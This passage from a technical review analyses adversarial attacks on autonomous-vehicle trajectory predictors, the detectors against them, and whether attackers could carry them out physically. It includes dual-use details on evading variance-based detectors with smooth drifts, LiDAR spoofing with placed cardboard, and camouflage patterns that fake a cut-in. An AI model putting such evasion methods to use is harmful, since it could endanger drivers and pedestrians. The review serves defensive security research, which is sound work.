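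In these experiments, training on human preferences did not always bring the simulation closer to real traffic statistics. When the simulated cars had to reach a set destination, it reduced collisions and road departures from 38.7% to 34.1%, but the deviation of simulated accelerations and jerks from the recorded ones rose from 0.564 to 0.734. The preference model could also be used to rate adversarial histories, but it learned from scenes that often contained gross errors, so someone would first have to check that it responds to shifts of 20 cm.

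### Dynamic time warping and Fréchet distance

Instead of using human judgement, researchers often measure how far an altered history lies from the original. The Fréchet distance and dynamic time warping both do this while allowing for differences in timing. *Computing Similarity between a Pair of Trajectories* (2013) explains them with two frogs joined by a leash, each hopping along one of the trajectories, able to pause but not go back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both frogs finish. Dynamic time warping is instead based on the hops that keep the leash short on average.

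For recorded points pᵢ and altered points qⱼ, let π be a pairing that keeps both sets in order and includes every point. In their usual discrete forms, the two distances are

$$F=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{(i,j)\in\pi}\lVert p_i-q_j\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{DTW}=\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\lVert p_i-q_j\rVert .$$

Neither distance reveals whether the motion is smooth. Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s, sampled at 2 Hz, and an attacker alters its two middle points by half a metre each:

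| History | Positions along the lane | Fréchet distance | Dynamic time warping | Computed accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0, 5, 10, 15 m | – | – | 0 and 0 m/s² |
| Steady braking | 0, 5.5, 10.5, 15 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | −2 and −2 m/s² |
| Hard braking, then acceleration | 0, 5.5, 9.5, 15 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | −6 and +6 m/s² |

Both altered histories have the same scores, although one shows gentle braking and the other shows a violent lurch. If the points are joined into continuous paths, the Fréchet distance is zero for both, because all three cars cover the same stretch of road.

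Plain displacement has a similar weakness. Schumann and colleagues treat larger displacements as a sign that an attack is more noticeable. By that standard, their drivable control attack is more noticeable than their position attack, even though no car could follow the position attack's histories.

For AdvDO, Cao and colleagues used five similarity measures taken from research on material properties. These are the results for two of them, together with a measure of the attack's influence on nearby road users:

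| Attack on AgentFormer with a map | Dynamic time warping | Fréchet distance | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset limits (*search*) | 0.356 | 0.249 | 2.33 |
| AdvDO, initial state fixed (*Opt-init*) | 0.230 | 0.143 | 1.34 |
| AdvDO, current state fixed (*Opt-end*) | 0.189 | 0.056 | 1.12 |

If the Fréchet values are in metres, the path of an AdvDO history typically differed from the original by at most 6 to 14 cm. The five drivers could hardly have seen a difference that small on a map, so most of the rule violations they found were probably already in the recordings or came from errors in the map.

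An observer in traffic cannot compare the altered history with the original, so closeness between the two helps an attacker only if the original looked ordinary and the alteration added nothing conspicuous, such as a sudden change of acceleration.

### Influence on other road users' plans

The last column of the table measures how much the alteration changes the attacker's influence on nearby road users. The underlying quantity, *sensitivity*, comes from work on judging forecasts by their importance to a planner. A planner assigns a cost to each possible path, and sensitivity describes how strongly that cost responds to a change in another vehicle's trajectory. Writing PI for this quantity, Cao and colleagues average it over the m road users within 5 m of the attacker's car and compare the altered and original histories:

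$$S(X)=\frac1m\sum_{i:\ \lVert X-X_i\rVert<5\,\text{m}}\mathrm{PI}(X,X_i),\qquad \Delta S=S(X_{\text{adv}})-S(X_{\text{orig}}).$$

Cao and colleagues interpret the smaller changes for AdvDO as evidence of more realistic behaviour. Unlike distance, the measure reflects that a 50 cm shift towards a neighbouring car affects other traffic more than the same shift on an empty road.

However, it measures how a car's movement affects other drivers' plans, not how the movement looks. A smooth drift towards another car can change the sensitivity a great deal and still look ordinary, while lurching back and forth with nobody nearby has no effect. Two cars in the same lane are about 4.5 m apart from centre to centre even when their bumpers touch, so the 5 m limit mostly restricts the measure to vehicles alongside. Increases and decreases can also cancel out if the published figures average the signed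 differences.

As far as the published evidence shows, none of these measures has been checked against people's judgement of driving. Cao and colleagues could have tested whether the trajectories their judges rejected had worse scores, but they report no such comparison. *Mixture-of-experts for handwriting trajectory reconstruction from IMU sensors* (2026) comes closest, reporting that Fréchet distance matched the researchers' own visual impressions better than dynamic time warping did. But they were looking at reconstructed handwriting, where the loops of an "f" matter and the speed of the pen is not visible.

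The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated traffic, measures realism statistically. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the benchmark estimates how probable recorded human driving is under the simulator's range of behaviour. Its nine components measure things such as speed, acceleration and the time left before a collision. The score rates how well a simulator reproduces human driving overall, so it would not show whether one altered history looks strange.

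### Detecting attacks by the variance of acceleration

Zhang and colleagues did not want automated vehicles to classify their adversarial trajectories as anomalies, but frequent changes in acceleration made the attacks detectable. Their detector calculates the variance of a car's acceleration over time and flags the trajectory if the variance exceeds a threshold.

On three-second trajectories from Apolloscape, the detector caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of normal trajectories. It did better than a standard classifier, a support vector machine, that used the size and direction of each acceleration. Zhang and colleagues set the detector's threshold using random perturbations instead of optimised attacks, so it needed no earlier examples of the attack.

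Even a very simple check detected 88% of these attacks. Each step stayed within three standard deviations, but the whole sequence did not look like ordinary driving.

The false alarms make the detector hard to use. If one car in 10,000 were attacking, the detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every attack it caught, so braking at every alarm would be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues proposed a milder response: smoothing only the flagged histories by averaging each position with its two neighbours. This reduced the prediction error under attack by 12% but raised it in normal traffic by 6%. Smoothing every history reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised it in normal traffic by 28%.

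The false alarms also make it harder to judge whether the attacks are plausible. Zhang and colleagues argue that their attacks are natural because a small fraction of normal trajectories shows the same pattern. At their threshold that fraction is more than a quarter, but Apolloscape's positions are probably noisy or contain large tracking errors. Many of the flagged trajectories may therefore reflect errors in the data rather than abrupt changes in speed.

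An attacker who knows the detector's rule can also evade it. In the earlier example of a simple forecaster, a small zigzag and a steady sideways drift each pushed the forecast 2 m to the side on average. The variance of the sideways acceleration is about 1.2 m²/s⁴ for the zigzag but practically zero for the drift, whose acceleration is steady, so the detector would not flag the drift.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers knew about their smoothing defence, but describe no attack that tries to keep the variance low. One of their case studies suggests that such an attack could succeed. The attacker's car moves smoothly into the automated vehicle's lane while the forecasts show it going straight, so the automated vehicle recognises the lane change 2.5 seconds late. Smoothing and extra training data did not prevent this, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smoothness of the path.

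### Detectors that learn what attacks look like

In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to detect the same kind of attack. Their detectors use two seconds of motion at 10 Hz, the map and the surrounding traffic.

The supervised version trains on both normal and attacked scenes. It compresses each scene into 32 numbers and learns to place normal scenes close together and attacked ones far from them. The unsupervised version trains only on normal driving. It learns to compress and reconstruct a trajectory using quantities such as the driver's intended direction and the time gap to the car in front. It treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack.

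The results below are areas under the ROC curve. Each is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Argoverse 1, average-error attack | Argoverse 1, sideways attack | Argoverse 2, average-error attack | Argoverse 2, sideways attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerations only, supervised | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
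| Learned, supervised | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Trajectory only, unsupervised | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Learned, unsupervised | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Jiao and colleagues say that the attacked and original histories look very similar to the human eye. Their figures support this, but they did not test it on people. If they are right, software can detect attacks that a human reviewer would miss, so a human study would not be enough to show that an attack is stealthy.

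The detectors' advantage over simple checks is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Jiao and colleagues compared them with a support vector machine on accelerations, but not with the variance rule, which had outperformed that method in the earlier study.

A classifier that used features of the map and surrounding traffic, without the extra supervised training, scored only 0.61 on the average-error attack, slightly below the 0.63 from accelerations alone. Training on attacked examples raised the score to 0.93, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to one attack algorithm rather than what makes driving abnormal. When Jiao and colleagues trained it on sideways attacks and tested it on average-error attacks, its score fell to 0.89. Both kinds of attack came from the same search method, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the detector would work on control-space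 attacks such as AdvDO.

False alarms also remain a problem. When the supervised detector was set to catch 80% of the average-error attacks on Argoverse 1, about 82% of its alarms were correct, judging by its published F1 score. For detectors close to chance level, about 28% of alarms were correct, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the test cases were attacks. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of around 6% for the supervised detector, well below the variance rule's 27% on Apolloscape. If one car in 10,000 were an attacker, a 6% rate would still mean about 750 false alarms for every attack caught.

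### Penalising curvature to avoid detection

In *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024), Dong and colleagues object that earlier attacks deviate so far from human driving that anomaly detectors can easily identify them. According to Schumann and colleagues, their attack penalises curvature and changes in curvature. The search therefore favours nearly straight paths with slow steering over zigzags.

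The attack uses an objective defined in Frenet coordinates, which separate movement along a reference path from movement across it. It also uses Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces strict limits with penalties in the objective. The search can then pass through trajectories that slightly violate the limits on its way to a better one, instead of shrinking or rejecting them at every step.

*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* reports success rates above 87% on two predictors and two datasets, with trajectories stealthier than those of earlier attacks. In a simulator, the attack made an automated vehicle brake hard. These results suggest that an attack can succeed without the jagged motion that led to the high detection rate in 2022.

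A curvature penalty covers only part of what an observer might notice. If a car alternates between braking and accelerating on a straight road, its path has zero curvature, so excluding that behaviour requires limits on acceleration and jerk. Penalising all curvature could also make a car cut a bend that ordinary drivers would follow.

### Monitoring forecast errors and inconsistent headings

Software can also monitor the forecasts themselves, by comparing each one with what the car does next. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses this idea to recognise traffic unlike the training data. Its method, CUSUM, keeps a running score W of the evidence that forecast errors have changed. In the standard form, for an error e at time t,

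$$W_t=\max\Big(0,\ W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}\Big),$$

where f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of errors in familiar and unfamiliar traffic. An error more typical of unfamiliar traffic raises the score, and the system gives an alarm when W passes a threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that errors also switch between low and high levels over time, and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

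These studies concern unusual traffic rather than deliberate attacks, but an attacker would find a monitor of forecast error hard to avoid, because the attack is meant to cause a large error. A smooth history can hide the attack only from a detector that examines motion. However, the monitor can measure an error only after the car has moved. It might stop an attack that misleads many forecasts in a row, but it would react too late to one that needs a single wrong forecast to trigger hard braking.

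Other detectors look for contradictions in the data. *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, proposes checking whether a vehicle's perceived states, especially its heading, are consistent from frame to frame. This could expose false positions inserted into the software, such as those of a car that slides sideways while facing forwards. It would do little against an attacker who physically drives the altered path, because the car's heading and movement would then agree.

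## Could an attacker drive the trajectory?

An attacker may be unable to produce a given history in real traffic, even if it is drivable and looks ordinary. The attacker has to compute the trajectory before knowing what the surrounding cars will do. The attacker's car then has to follow it closely enough that the intended shifts still reach the predictor after passing through the victim's sensors and tracker. One wrong forecast may also be too brief to affect the victim's driving, so the trajectory may have to cause several wrong forecasts in a row.

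### Planning against traffic that has not happened yet

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the recorded movements of every other road user. They removed this advantage in a supplementary test on 75 Apolloscape scenarios. The attacker observed three seconds of traffic, used GRIP++ to forecast everyone else's next three seconds, and computed the adversarial trajectory from those forecasts. The attack, which also targeted GRIP++, caused 95% as much error as it had with the recorded movements.

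That 95% is an average over six attack goals, and the loss is concentrated in one of them. The average ADE was 6.82 m, compared with 7.14 m in the main experiment. The sideways attacks lost almost nothing, but pushing the forecast ahead of the car produced an error of 3.92 m, down from 4.80 m. The main experiment used 100 scenarios rather than 75, so the choice of scenes may explain part of this difference.

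The high overall figure fits the earlier finding that the prediction error depends mostly on the attacking car's own history, so the attacker can misjudge the rest of the traffic without weakening the attack much.

However, a large forecast error threatens the victim only if the false path crosses the victim's own. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, object that adversarial trajectories assume the victim drives at a certain speed. If the attacker expects 10 m/s and the victim does 11 m/s, the victim is 3 m further along than expected after three seconds. A false lane change meant to end just in front of the victim may end beside it. The 95% result does not address this because it measures forecast error, not the victim's response.

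The attacker also needs a trajectory for the next three seconds almost immediately, and the search by Tan and colleagues was far too slow for that. They suggest using a library of prepared trajectories, but the attacker would then have to find a stored scene that resembles the current one.

### Following the path accurately, at the right moments

The published attacks typically move points by 0.1 to 1 m. When the attack by Schumann and colleagues targeted ADE and also limited the future trajectory, the largest shift was 15 cm. An attacker's car would have to follow its path with errors well below these values.

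Lou and colleagues consider an adversarial trajectory hard to drive because of a car's kinematic constraints. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) also cite limited positioning precision and varying road conditions. Neither study measured how far a real car strays from such a trajectory, nor did Zhang and colleagues or Cao and colleagues, so the difficulty is plausible but unquantified.

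The test car that Lou and colleagues used had a satellite receiver with correction signals that located it to within centimetres. An attacker with similar equipment would know their car's position accurately enough for most of these attacks, but would still have to steer and brake it to the right position at the right time.

How accurately the attacker must drive depends on how quickly the driving errors change. For the velocity-extending forecaster from the discussion of *DTP-Attack*, shifts of δ₀ at the last history point and δ₋₁ at the one before it move the forecast sideways by an average of 7.5δ₀ − 6.5δ₋₁. If the car is 10 cm too far left at both points, the forecast moves by only 10 cm. If it is 10 cm too far left at one point and 10 cm too far right at the next, the forecast moves by 1.4 m.

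A car that is 10 cm off its path is usually still off to the same side half a second later, which helps the attacker. The victim's measurement errors may change much faster. If each measured position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 m, half the size of an attack that aims for 2 m. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 20 cm, that of the forecast error rises to 2 m, as large as the attack.

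An outside attacker also cannot see when the victim's software records a position. The samples could fall up to a quarter of a second from the planned moments on a system that samples at 2 Hz, and up to a twentieth of a second at 10 Hz. In the earlier example, a small zigzag and a steady drift each push the forecast 2 m to the side. If the final sample comes a quarter of a second early, the zigzag pushes it only about 0.5 m, while the drift still pushes it 1.5 m. Attacks that rely on abrupt changes between samples therefore need precise synchronisation, but smooth ones largely do not.

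The closest published test of tolerance to such errors is the noise experiment by Tan and colleagues. Their attack remained largely effective despite the noise, but the study's results without an attack contain oddities that make it weak evidence for a general conclusion.

### What the victim's tracker would pass on

Experiments on recorded datasets feed the altered positions directly to the predictor. On the road, the victim's tracker would first estimate those positions from sensor data, and many trackers smooth their estimates. A tracker should not reject a trajectory that a car actually drives, but smoothing would flatten rapid shifts in it.

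Smoothing experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest how much of the attack's effect would remain after a tracker filters the trajectory. When they smoothed the histories during both training and testing, and also trained the predictors on randomly perturbed trajectories, the error under attack fell by 26% on average, but the error in normal traffic rose by 11%. The attacker in these tests knew about the smoothing and optimised the trajectory to account for it, so a tracker whose filter the attacker does not know might weaken the attack more.

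In one of their case studies, the attacker drives about 10 m in front of the automated vehicle and varies its speed slightly, which makes the predictor forecast braking. The average error towards the rear rises from 0.22 m to 2.99 m, one of the forecast paths is half as long as before, and the planner decides to slow down. Smoothing works well against this attack because it evens out the speed changes. It did not help in the case study where a smooth path hid a real lane change.

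### Sustaining the effect over three seconds

A planner that receives a new forecast every half second can correct its course once the forecasts improve. Zhang and colleagues therefore also optimised single trajectories to mislead every forecast over a period of up to three seconds. On Apolloscape, this weakened the attack considerably:

| Apolloscape, average of three predictors | Attack on one forecast | Attack on all forecasts over 3 s |
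|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 142% |
| Increase in FDE | 206% | 127% |
| Mean sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Mean deviation along the road | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Deviations above half a lane width (1.85 m) | 53.6% | 22% |

The 6.31 m figure may be too high, since the separate results for the three predictors average about 4.5 m. Even using 4.5 m, the deviation along the road fell by about two thirds.

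Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the positions that consecutive histories share. Yu and colleagues add that some histories still contain many normal points, which dilute the attack.

A third reason applies to attacks that push the forecast in one direction: a car cannot appear to move left for three seconds without actually moving left. With Apolloscape's six forecast steps, the velocity-extending forecaster moves sideways by an average of δₜ + 3.5(δₜ − δₜ₋₁), where δₜ is the car's shift at the time of the forecast. Averaged over n consecutive forecasts, most of the terms cancel:

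$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\delta_t+3.5(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})\big]=\bar\delta+\frac{3.5}{n}\,(\delta_n-\delta_0),$$

where δ̄ is the mean shift. If no point may move more than 1 m, a single forecast can be off by up to 8 m, but six forecasts in a row can be off by at most 2.2 m on average. A car that drifts steadily from 1 m right of its recorded path to 1 m left of it over the three seconds achieves 1.3 m. The learned predictors' 0.95 m sideways is of the same order.

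Errors to the left and right do not cancel in ADE, because both count as positive. A trajectory that makes the forecast swing from side to side can therefore keep ADE high throughout. This would explain why the increase in ADE fell by only two fifths, while the mean sideways deviation fell by three fifths. A forecast that keeps changing sides is less likely to lead a planner to treat the car as changing lanes.

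Some attacks need only a few bad forecasts. In the main case study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker drives alongside the automated vehicle and never moves more than 0.5 m from the recorded path. The average leftward error over three seconds rises from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, which is below the half-lane threshold. But in the first three forecasts, the attacker's predicted path crosses the automated vehicle's, so the planning logic tries to stop the vehicle before the crossing point.

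Stopping there would require a deceleration of 12 m/s². Good tyres on a dry road allow about 10 m/s², so a real vehicle would overshoot even under maximum braking. Defensive training reduced the average error to 0.91 m and the required deceleration to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking. This one selected scene shows that a trajectory within half a metre of the original can trigger such a response, but not how often that happens.

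### Attacking a predictor the attacker does not have

Most of these results assume access to the victim's predictor. Without it, an attacker has to rely on a trajectory computed for a substitute model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Apolloscape, using a score that divides the error on the new model by the error on the model for which they computed the attack. They averaged this ratio over the six attack goals:

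| Predictor under attack | Trajectory computed on FQA | Trajectory computed on GRIP++ | Trajectory computed on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | – | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | – | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | – |

About 90% of the transferred trajectories increased the error, but often only slightly. The score makes the increase look larger because it includes the errors a predictor makes without any attack. Trajectron++ would have scored about 7% even if the transferred trajectories had done nothing, so its scores of 15.5% and 16.5% represent very little additional error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks computed on simpler models do not affect the additional motion features that Trajectron++ uses.

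Cao and colleagues measured transfer by the increase in error alone, which is a fairer test. Attacks kept at least 77% of their effect when moved between versions of the same model with and without a map, but that figure applies only to an attacker who already knows which type of model the victim uses. Attacks also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, and Cao and colleagues conclude that attacks on unseen models are feasible in the real world.

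### Tests with a driving system in the loop

Zhang and colleagues reproduced their attack on Baidu's driving software Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. The attacker's car followed an adversarial trajectory next to the Apollo vehicle. Apollo's predictor forecast a lane change that did not happen, and the Apollo vehicle braked.

This result is important because Apollo is a complete driving system rather than a research model, but it is a single demonstration. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate, no braking force and no accelerations for the attacking car. The accelerations matter because Apollo's predictor samples at 10 Hz, and at that rate moving a single point by 5 cm requires 10 m/s². A simulator can also place a car exactly where the attack requires, so the test does not show that a physical car could follow the trajectory.

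Cao and colleagues simulated how the attack affected two planners in 150 nuScenes scenes. The rule-based planner keeps the vehicle near the middle of its lane. The other planner can choose from more varied paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the vehicle's controls over a short period ahead. In the open-loop test, the vehicle followed the whole of one six-second plan. In the closed-loop test, it made a new plan every half second while the attack targeted six consecutive forecasts.

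| Outcome under attack, out of 150 scenes | Rule-based planner | MPC planner |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, one fixed plan | 26 | 10 |
| Collisions, new plan every 0.5 s | 12 | 7 |
| Vehicle left the road, one fixed plan | – | 43 |
| Vehicle left the road, new plan every 0.5 s | – | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved how often the rule-based planner collided and how often the MPC planner left the road. The closed-loop collision rates, 8% and 5%, are more relevant to real driving than the open-loop rates, since no automated vehicle drives for six seconds without updating its plan.

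Even the closed-loop numbers do not show how many collisions the attack caused, because Cao and colleagues list no results for the same planners without an attack. The MPC planner may leave the road in some scenes anyway, and the rule-based planner cannot avoid head-on collisions.

The other cars also replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react. In one illustrated case, the attack makes the automated vehicle stop, and another vehicle hits it from behind. A real driver might have braked in time, but a replayed car keeps following its recording. Replay can also create collisions without any attack, because the automated vehicle does not drive exactly where the recording vehicle did.

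The attack maximised the forecast error, not the chance of a collision, so an attacker who aimed directly at a crash might cause more collisions. But the simulated attacker knew the model and everyone's future movements, and followed the trajectory perfectly. The 12 and 7 collisions are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real driver could cause.

### No track or road test so far

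None of the attacks on vehicle predictors discussed here appears to have been tested with a real car driving the computed trajectory. Lou and colleagues described their method in 2024 as the first physical-world attack on trajectory prediction, but it uses a parked car. *DTP-Attack* (2026) still assumes that an attacker drives a precisely calculated path. A test with a driven car may exist elsewhere, but recent work does not seem to build on one.

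*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes experiments with small model cars in which the attacker's car drives ahead of the victim. A phone on the rear of the attacker's car displays images that mislead the victim's camera-based driving software into following a route the attacker has chosen. The deception comes from the images rather than the path of the attacker's car, so the experiments do not test whether a car can follow an adversarial trajectory.

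The pedestrian experiments by Wang, Man and colleagues come closest to testing deceptive movement, but their volunteers performed simplified manoeuvres instead of the optimised path. A car under software control could follow a path more accurately than a person on foot, but the attacker would be just as uncertain about what the victim's sensors record.

### The danger to the attacker

Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* that attackers may not want to drive adversarial trajectories because they could endanger themselves. They make this point in a single sentence and do not test it.

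How convincing it is depends on the attacker's goal. To fake a lane change, the attacker stays in a neighbouring lane while the victim brakes. The greatest danger is to the vehicle behind the victim. To fake braking, the attacker drives in front and makes the victim fall back. Neither manoeuvre puts the attacker at much obvious risk.

An attacker who hides a real lane change, by contrast, moves into the victim's lane, and the victim recognises this late, so the attacker's car is the one most likely to be hit. In the missed-collision attack by Schumann and colleagues, the attacker aims to hit the victim. A cautious driver would therefore avoid the most dangerous attacks. An attacker could reduce the personal risk by having software drive an empty car, but the car would remain at the scene as evidence.

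Zheng and colleagues instead alter the predictor's map, and report that this raised forecast errors on nuScenes by 29% to 110%. This attack involves no driving, but the attacker has to gain access to the server from which the victim downloads its maps.

### Making a parked car appear to move

An attacker can also leave the car where it is and distort what the victim perceives. Lou and colleagues placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car. The victim detects objects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Reflections from the cardboard shift or turn the box that the victim's software draws around the parked car. The tracker records these errors as past movement, so the predictor forecasts that the car will pull out.

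Vehicle dynamics do not limit this attack because no vehicle has to drive the false history. Most position errors caused by the cardboard were within 1 m, similar to the deviation bounds for driven attacks, but the perceived heading could flip by about 180 degrees from one frame to the next, which no car can do. The attacker is limited to the detection errors that objects near the car can cause. Lou and colleagues measured these errors for many object positions and kept their perturbations within two standard deviations of the mean in each group of similar errors. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues are also statistical, but they describe driving instead of detection errors.

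On 100 nuScenes scenes, the attack achieved a "collision rate" of up to 63%. This is the share of cases in which the parked car's forecast path crossed the victim's planned path, whether or not a crash followed, so it is not comparable to the simulated collisions in AdvDO. In a larger set of 400 runs at various speeds, more than half of the victim's new plans included sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

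Lou and colleagues also tested the attack with a real LiDAR-equipped car, which drove past a parked Tesla at 5 or 10 km/h. They counted a trial as successful if the planned path changed by more than 1 m on average. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with the cardboard in the calculated positions and in none of 10 trials with it in random positions.

These are the strongest physical results for an attack on trajectory prediction, but they have limits. Lou and colleagues ran the driving software on sensor data recorded by the test car, so the car did not have to carry out the resulting plans in traffic. A vehicle doing 10 km/h can also stop within about half a metre once the brakes engage, so sudden braking is much less dangerous than at highway speed.

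The cardboard attack also needs precision, but placing cardboard precisely is easier than driving precisely. When Lou and colleagues moved each piece of cardboard by 10 cm, three of five trials succeeded, and with 30 cm only one did. Somebody placing cardboard next to a parked car can measure the positions and correct mistakes before the victim arrives, while a driver has only one chance to get each position right, and has to do it while moving.

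Yu and colleagues developed the parked-car attack further so that it misleads several forecasts in a row. They tested it on 50 nuScenes scenes, without a real vehicle:

| Share of forecasts that cross the victim's plan | Method of Lou and colleagues | Method of Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At the planned moment | 42% | 64% |
| Average over four consecutive steps | 26% | 53% |
| On AgentFormer, using positions computed for another predictor | 28% | 26% |

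The main advance is the longer-lasting effect, since the newer method stayed at or above 38% at all four steps. The difference at the planned moment is less certain, because changing one search setting moved the newer method's result between 44% and 68%, a range as wide as the gap between the two methods. On an unfamiliar predictor, the advantage in crossing forecasts disappeared.

Yu and colleagues also report that their method tolerates a victim up to 1 m from the expected position. They found that the older method of Lou and colleagues fails after an offset of 10 cm. In the real-car tests, however, it still succeeded in five of ten trials with the victim's path shifted by 1 m to either side.

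The impossible movements give defenders something to check. With the kinematic bicycle model, Lou and colleagues computed the largest heading change a car could make between two frames:

$$\Delta h_{\max}=\frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w},$$

where v is the perceived speed, Δt the time between frames, θ_max the largest steering angle and L_w the distance between the axles. Their detector flagged a scene if at least two frames exceeded this limit. It caught 44.5% of attacked scenes, and replacing the suspicious states with ones predicted by the vehicle model reduced the collision rate from 40% to 25%.

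A stricter curvature limit would probably catch more attacks. Lou and colleagues assumed a steering angle of 1 radian (57 degrees), which with their 2.5 m wheelbase allows a curvature of 0.62 per metre, about three times the usual cap of 0.2. If the perceived car jumps by 1 m between frames, their check accepts a turn of up to 36 degrees, compared with 11 under the usual cap. But a stricter limit would also raise more false alarms, because normal detection errors can make a parked car appear to move and turn.

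Such a check would be less useful against smooth false motion. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, cover a car with a fixed pattern that looks different to the victim's cameras as the viewing angle changes. They optimise the pattern so that the car's perceived position shifts a little further in each of three consecutive frames, because a tracker may suppress an error that appears in only one. The car then appears to cut in gradually. Both parked and moving cars can carry the pattern, and the driver of a moving one can drive normally.

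The attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases when the pattern was added digitally to recorded camera images from nuScenes. The attacker needs access to the victim's perception model or a similar one, but need not know its predictor or planner. For such an attacker, making the victim misperceive a car is easier than driving that car along a computed path, and limits on acceleration and steering do not constrain this attack.
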